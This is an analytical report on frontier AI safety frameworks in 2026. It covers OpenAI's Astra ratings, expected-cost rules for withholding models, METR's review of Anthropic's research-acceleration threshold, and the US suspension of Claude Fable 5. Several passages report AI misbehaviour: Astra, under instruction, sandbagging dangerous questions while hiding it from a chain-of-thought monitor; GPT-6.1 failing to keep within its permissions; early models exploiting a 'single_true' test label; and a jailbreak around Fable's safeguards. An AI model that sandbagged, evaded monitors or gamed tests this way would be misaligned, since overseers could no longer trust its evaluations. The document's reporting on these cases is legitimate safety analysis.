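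When Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI delayed parts of its development but did not stop all of it. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. In that announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover criminals using the model and the model taking harmful actions without permission, and that it believed the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders had no standard written in advance to check this against, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development.

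The safeguards also determined the form of the release. The standard version of Astra blocks most advanced security work. Approved defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue, a version with looser restrictions. OpenAI asked each version to write demonstration attacks, which security staff use to prove that a flaw is real. The standard version completed 2.4 per cent of these tasks, and Daybreak Blue completed 92 per cent. A Critical rating describes the capabilities of the underlying model, so a customer can learn little from it about what the product will do.

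Outside evaluators did more to test the safeguards than to set the risk category. Four private firms tried to find jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Bad results could have delayed the launch, but OpenAI would still have decided which results justified a delay.

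In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. The reported evidence was OpenAI's own, with no outside finding behind the decision.

The two cases show that a higher category does not necessarily make a release less likely. Astra reached the top level for cybersecurity, but OpenAI released the model because it trusted the safeguards. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 was its conduct, for which the framework has no High or Critical level. OpenAI considers conduct later, when it judges whether the model will reliably obey its restrictions. An evaluator who wants to influence a release may therefore achieve more by testing a model's behaviour and safeguards than by providing more evidence of its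 capabilities.

### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid moral judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

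In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, when scientists choose methods and interpret data. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. Counting the borderline cases as tumours raises the chance of a false alarm but lowers the chance of missing a danger.

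OpenAI faced a similar choice in scoring Astra's refusals in the biology tests. It counted them as successes, which probably overstated what the model knew, because counting them as failures would probably have understated it. This was reasonable, since underrating a model that can help make a weapon would be much worse than overrating one that can't.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence to demand but may not take the place of evidence. On this view, an evaluator may ask for stronger proof that safeguards work because an epidemic would kill so many people, but it may not use the expense of a delay as a reason to report that they work.

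### When to withhold a model

The argument can be turned into a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, B the loss from withholding a safe model, and L the loss from releasing a dangerous one. B includes lost profits and lost benefits to users, such as fixes that defenders would have made to software flaws.

If the developer releases the model, the expected cost is pL. If it withholds the model, the expected cost is (1 − p)B. Withholding is better when:

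pL > (1 − p)B

pL + pB > B

p > B ÷ (B + L)

In the earlier example, a model that passed a test still had a 7 per cent chance of being dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, then L = 99B and the threshold is 1 per cent, so the developer should withhold the model. If L = 9B, the threshold is 10 per cent and the developer should release it. The decision changes when L is about 13 times B, so two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about the release if one puts L above that level and the other puts it below.

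Developers can also release a model with restrictions. Suppose the restrictions would prevent 95 per cent of the harm from a dangerous model and keep 80 per cent of the benefit of a safe one. With p at 7 per cent, the expected costs are:

| Choice | If L = 99B | If L = 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Release in full | 6.93B | 0.63B |
| Withhold | 0.93B | 0.93B |
| Release with restrictions | 0.53B | 0.22B |

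The restricted release is the best choice in both columns, which helps explain why OpenAI chose one for Astra. But if L = 99B and the restrictions prevented less than about 89 per cent of the harm, withholding the model would be better again. The results of a safeguard evaluation can therefore determine whether the model should be released, even if everyone already agrees that it is dangerous.

Restrictions can also hinder legitimate use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. SecureBio measured a similar effect in biology, where Astra allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 99 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

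The threshold also depends on whose losses the formula counts. A developer loses sales if it withholds a safe model, but people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous one. Suppose L = 99B for society as a whole, and the developer would bear all of the loss from a delay but only a tenth of the harm. Its own threshold would then be about 9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and it would release a model with a 7 per cent chance of being dangerous, even if it interpreted every test correctly. This is a good reason to give people outside the company some say in how much risk is acceptable.

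Developers have so far avoided putting a number on how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not specify an acceptable probability of harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that without a stated level of assurance the framework isn't much of a commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

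Precise numbers would be hard to defend, since nobody knows the true value of p or L for a new model. A developer could still say roughly how many times worse it considers a false assurance than a false alarm. Evaluators would then know how strong their evidence had to be.

### Jeffrey's reply to Rudner

Replying to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. He pointed out that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so there is no single level of confidence at which a scientist should declare it safe.

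Jeffrey's division of labour suits AI evaluation well. A 7 per cent chance of danger might be acceptable for a trial with a few banks but not for publishing the weights, which the developer could not recall. An evaluator who reports the probability can inform both decisions, but one who reports only "safe" or "High" has already made part of the decision for everyone. The division also fits evaluators' usual position. There is some reason to trust them about the tests, but they have no special right to decide how much risk the public should bear.

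Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 7 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 7 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was good enough. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a further hypothesis about it. Douglas's argument is harder to answer, because someone has to decide how to classify a refusal or a borderline tumour before calculating any probability.

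In practice, evaluators also seldom know a real test's sensitivity, and they cannot calculate a reliable probability without it. Usually the closest they can come to Jeffrey's ideal is to show how the result changes under different choices. OpenAI did this when it published Astra's biology scores with and without the adjustment for refusals, so a reader who thinks the adjustment is too cautious can use the raw score.

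### What the categories leave out

Sociologists call turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing "commensuration." In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens write that a common measure lets people compare things they otherwise could not, and takes less effort than studying each case, but discards whatever does not fit. Espeland had studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded the Yavapai people's land. Officials could put a price on the land, but many Yavapai refused to treat it as something with a price.

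An executive can't personally compare a virology test with an attack on a web browser, but can use risk categories to see that Astra is High in one field and Critical in the other. Models with the same rating can still differ. OpenAI rated two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, High in both biology and cybersecurity and gave them the same set of additional safeguards. Without these, Sol refused 85.8 per cent of jailbreak attempts in one biology test and Luna refused 73.8 per cent.

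Harms that have no category are a more serious problem. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions keep the list short enough for staff to test every major model for everything on it, but they tend to leave out slow damage and dangers that have no good test.

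The first version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion as a risk category. A model would reach the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025 because persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and because it thought many of the solutions lay with society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepted that society must respond but denied that this let OpenAI "off the hook". OpenAI still bans political manipulation and investigates misuse, but if an evaluator now showed that a model was extraordinarily persuasive, no threshold would oblige OpenAI to act before launch.

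OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, for different reasons. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so the company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and nuclear weapons are very hard to build without rare materials and specialised equipment. Both points are fair, but the fact that OpenAI can't fully test the risk doesn't show that the danger is small. Government institutes that can test in classified settings are best placed to fill this gap.

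Astra exposed another gap. One way to supervise a model is to have a second program monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. UK AISI found that Astra could follow instructions about the form of this reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, against 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with more control over its written reasoning may be better at hiding its intentions. When OpenAI told Astra to answer questions on dangerous subjects badly and hide that it was doing so, a program reading its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol.

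Astra did this only under instruction, and OpenAI found it better than its predecessor at respecting safety restrictions. Still, the company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. A model that hides its abilities could receive too low a rating in any category. OpenAI's framework lists such behaviour as a subject for research and sets no High or Critical level for it. The company wrote that it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well behaved, and promised more detail later. If OpenAI published the limit, outside evaluators would have something definite to test.

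Stelling and colleagues found a similar weakness across the industry, with most of the twelve developers scoring close to zero on plans to look for dangers they had not already identified. Outside evaluators could be particularly useful here because they are free to investigate dangers the developer never thought to put in a category. But because these dangers have no category, the framework has no rule for what should happen when evaluators find one.

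### Models that only staff use

Safety frameworks developed around release decisions, and their rules for models used inside the company are less complete. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers important agents that only its staff use, but the requirements vary by category. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model rated High for biology needs protection against theft, but safeguards against misuse are required only before external release. A model rated High for self-improvement needs only security controls, although a model that speeds up AI research could have most of its effect without being released.

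When the Hugging Face break-in happened, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the strictest rules for development did not apply to the models involved. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If that is right, the models were more dangerous in a test inside the company than they would have been in customers' hands. Even a well-run pre-release evaluation of the public version would have missed the problem.

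OpenAI now monitors all internal use of Astra in which the model can operate software tools, including training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk that made better monitoring and containment throughout training more urgent. But outsiders still learn about internal use mainly from what the company chooses to publish. System cards normally come out at launch, so a model that OpenAI shelved, such as GPT-6.1, can be in use inside the company without one.

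California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish frameworks describing their approach to internal use as well as public release. It does not require them to give outside evaluators access, and a company can rate an internal model's risk without anyone else knowing that the model exists.

### Rewriting the thresholds

Developers can also change the categories. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. Some changes made the framework more demanding. Self-improvement had been part of a broad category called model autonomy, but OpenAI gave it separate thresholds because a sudden acceleration in AI research could be hard to follow and impossible to reverse. OpenAI moved other parts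 of the old category, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to its research list, on the grounds that nobody yet understood these threats well enough to measure them.

The tests used to apply the thresholds change more often than the thresholds themselves and attract less attention. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three earlier tests for Critical biology. One of the retired tests asked a model to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI found that some early versions of its models had inferred that only one answer was correct from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". Dropping such a test is sensible, but every replacement needs a new indicative threshold, so a developer could make a category harder to reach without changing its definition.

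In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. An evaluator who reports a catastrophic risk will have to say which definition applies.

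Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument for such a change is that a pause by one careful company does little good if less careful ones continue.

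OpenAI's framework has a similar but narrower clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

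This reasoning is attractive because L, in the formula for withholding a model, should include only the additional harm that a release would cause. If criminals can already use a rival's equally dangerous model, one more release adds less harm, so L falls and the threshold for withholding rises. The calculation may be correct for each company individually. But if every developer relaxes its safeguards in response to the others, they can all end up accepting a risk that none would have chosen alone. Stelling and colleagues warn of this problem in frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival slows the process but doesn't set a minimum standard, because the rival can lower its own standards further.

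Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The highest overall score they gave was 34 per cent, for Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite, and the median was 18 per cent. These scores measure what companies put in writing, so a company with a vague document may behave better than its score suggests. Developers may also have more reason to be vague now that California can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks.

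Developers need to revise some old thresholds because they were based on poor tests or a poor understanding of the danger. The timing of a revision can help outsiders judge it. If a developer revises a threshold a year before any of its models comes near it, the developer has most likely learned something. If it does so a week after a model has crossed the threshold, evaluators should report the result under both the old and new definitions.

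## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Five days earlier METR had published an eleven-week study of the company's internal data, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR called its access to the data unprecedented, but it had no power to rule on the threshold, since Anthropic wrote the definition, interpreted it and decided when it applied.

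### What counts as a doubling

The threshold exists because of a feedback loop. If AI does more of the work in building new models, each model arrives sooner and can speed up work on the next. Developers then have less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls the danger point "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a phrase the company repeated in its share prospectus, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

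*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can reach the threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In November the company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to this.

The dispute is over the other route, which depends on how fast Anthropic's models improve. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace, defined as "as much progress in one year" as the baseline pace would produce in two. It uses two baselines: the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so extra staff or computing power alone would not be enough. And it must seem likely that progress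 would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

### The August risk report

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but less confidently than before, because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The conclusion therefore depended more on the pace of progress, and Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

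METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company as also writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

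The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But measurements of this kind are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from two, and a reader of the public report could easily have imagined a comfortable margin. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. It did not conclude that Anthropic's verdict was wrong. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

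The verdict for July therefore depended partly on the standard of proof. OpenAI had tightened its security around Astra as soon as it could not rule out Critical capability. By that standard, Anthropic would have had to treat its threshold as crossed in August, because it privately thought this was plausible. The wording Zinner quotes from Anthropic's policy does not specify how sure the company must be.

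In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey's sample and questions were too weak to show much about the level of risk.

Anthropic kept publishing estimates while METR worked on the second review. In September it put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7.

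### METR's study of Anthropic's data

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held around 15 interviews with staff and examined data on test scores, training methods, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

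To measure progress across several years of models, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. A company's pace of improvement is the slope of its best score over time. Since October 2025, Anthropic's pace has been an estimated 1.9 times what it was before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. They made a considerable difference, because someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because of newer, unreleased models.

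METR then combined the scores with its other evidence to reach an overall judgement:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

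The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and applies only to tasks with a clear goal that testers can easily check. Messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more research tasks, in which case the estimate might be too low.

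The figure is lower when other developers are included, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than theirs are.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a different objection, which Luisa Rodriguez described in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a run of that size tends to bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, the scores show a pace only about 1.4 times the old one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. If he is right, Ord's criticism weakens the public case for a doubling more than it weakens METR's own, though nobody outside METR and Anthropic can tell by how much.

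### How much of the increase came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably contributed a lot to the start of the acceleration in late 2025, but METR thought AI had since become the main cause.

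Part of the evidence came from informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff. Employees using the strongest internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Staff also said that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, and that AI working alone made few contributions.

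The timing is better evidence, because progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. That fits an explanation based on AI, but it cannot establish a share as exact as 80 per cent. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number.

The 80 per cent matters because a doubled pace does not mean that AI doubled it. Let the old pace be 1, the new pace r, and AI's share of the increase s. If the causes simply add together, the pace with AI's contribution alone would be:

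1 + s(r − 1)

With r = 2 and s = 0.8, this comes to 1.8. AI added 0.8 to the old pace, and everything else added 0.2. Other values of r from METR's range give quite different answers if AI's share stays the same:

| Overall pace | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 2.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.6 |

The causes may also multiply each other's effects, in which case AI's part of a doubling would be a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Either way, if the policy required AI alone to double the pace, METR's central estimates would be below that threshold.

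The policy does not seem to require AI alone to double the pace. According to Zinner, the overall pace must double, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Eighty per cent is a substantial part in any ordinary sense. The condition about a substantial part would be unnecessary if AI had to supply the whole doubling.

The choice of baseline leaves more room for argument. One of Anthropic's two baselines is the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. The company could take this to be the old pace of 1, and METR's estimate of 2 would then just meet the test. But it could also take it to be the pace its current staff and computers would reach without AI. In the example, that pace is 1.2, and the actual pace of 2 is only 1.67 times as fast. The first reading fits the rest of the definition better, because under the second, AI would be responsible for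 the entire difference and the company would not need to ask about AI's share.

The other baseline is the fastest progress sustained without much help from AI, whereas METR used an average over 19 months. If Anthropic once sustained a pace 25 per cent above that average, then twice the average would be only 1.6 times the company's best pace.

METR's evidence also bears on whether the trend would lead to further acceleration. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

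Two careful readers could accept every number in METR's report and still disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, if they used different baselines or had different views of how certain Anthropic had to be.

### Cotra's reading and McCandlish's response

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote when the report came out that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, judging by the report and the company's policy. She described the investigation as her colleagues' work, and her own reading went further than METR's official review, which had called a crossing by mid-July plausible. The two are compatible because METR's estimate of a doubling was for October and Anthropic had trained stronger models in the meantime. Cotra's reading is also the more natural one if the policy counts the overall pace and METR's central estimate is about right.

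Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He did not say whether the company had crossed the threshold, but he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood in relation to the policy.

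McCandlish's partial agreement is useful evidence for outsiders because he had access to the material that Anthropic removed from the public report and could have noticed if METR had misread it. Commentators who endorsed METR's conclusion after reading only the public version added much less evidence. McCandlish's interests make his statement harder to weigh, because Anthropic was about to sell shares. Rapid progress might attract investors, but news that the company had reached one of its own danger thresholds might deter them.

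### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

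Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap" and worsen the risks METR feared.

This argument has some force, because if the evidence shows which uses of AI save the most research time, other companies could copy them. But the same information is worth money to Anthropic, and an outsider cannot tell which reason led to a particular cut. The argument is weaker for the private estimates in the August risk report, since competitors would have learned very little about how to double the pace from an admission that it might already have doubled.

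The redactions made readers rely on METR's judgement about evidence they could not see, more than METR itself thought ideal. There are reasons to give that judgement some weight. METR took no payment from Anthropic, openly criticised the company's risk report and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, disclosed disagreements within its own team. But METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same access might have settled on a different figure, and readers have no way to find out. The writer thezvi has endorsed Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let a second set of readers see the full report.

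### The announcement in the prospectus

Anthropic's position changed quickly in the filings for its share sale. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

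Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 the day before that last filing. In the system card, it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the filing covers the company's progress as a whole and the models it expects to build.

METR may have influenced the decision. It finished its work on 29 October, and Anthropic had to read the full report before publication to redact it. But Anthropic had its own data and forecasts and was already preparing an analysis, so the order of events does not prove that METR changed the company's mind. The share sale may have mattered too. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face expensive lawsuits, so it has a strong reason to disclose clearly there what it might put more vaguely in a safety report.

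Test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that bases the decision on expectations can act sooner than one that waits for clear scores. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to examine than a past trend. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not report them because of Anthropic's redactions. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them, or give a date.

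As of 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest entry was still the August risk report. The company had thus announced its decision in a legal document for investors before publishing the analysis that McCandlish had promised. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and that further reports would follow.

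Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, which the company calls "eyes on everything". They also include more security research and regular tests of whether its models are trustworthy. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own. In the November filing, it wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

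## When governments can stop or withdraw a model

Nobody outside Anthropic could have made it declare that its threshold had been crossed. A government can overrule a developer if a law lets it, but few such laws exist. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline using export rules it had mostly used to restrict chip sales to China. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had explicit power to have models withdrawn. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, then removed it before it took effect.

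### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked a wide range of cybersecurity requests, including many that were probably harmless. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

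Before Fable's launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic said at the launch that it expected people to find narrower jailbreaks. It did not need approval from any of the testers, including the government's, to release the model.

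### Amazon's finding

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards that led the model to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

According to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

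Amazon may have been acting partly in response to a government request. A source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Amazon said it doesn't discuss such conversations.

Accounts of the next day also conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to act and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

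### The order of 12 June

The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. This was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline, according to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

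Anthropic objected publicly the same day. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It also said the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases. The company obeyed the order without believing the finding behind it, which shows that decision authority can work without epistemic authority.

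Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted a statute with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

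The government made its public case mostly through remarks by current and former officials. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, though the basis for their suspicion was unclear. Anthropic disputed this and said officials had never raised it with the company.

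Some people suspected that the order was politically motivated. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the company was fighting that decision in court. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order. The suspicion was reasonable, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But even if officials had a political motive, they could still have been right about the model, so the technical evidence has to be judged separately.

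### How serious the weakness was

Anthropic later repeated the work on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company concluded that the technique had exposed routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

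That conclusion obviously served Anthropic's interests, but it also had some independent support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper, and she thought its contents should never have led to an export control, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that more than 100 security experts and technology executives also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. If Moussouris was right that no other outside expert had read the paper, the other signatories could say little about Amazon's finding, though they could still speak with authority about what other models can do.

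The comparison with other models matters a great deal to the decision, because L in the earlier rule for withholding a model counts only the harm that a release adds. Suppose L would be 9B if no other model had the dangerous ability, so that the government should act when the probability of danger exceeds 10 per cent. If 95 per cent of that harm would happen anyway through other models, L falls to 0.45B. The threshold becomes:

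B ÷ (B + 0.45B) ≈ 69%

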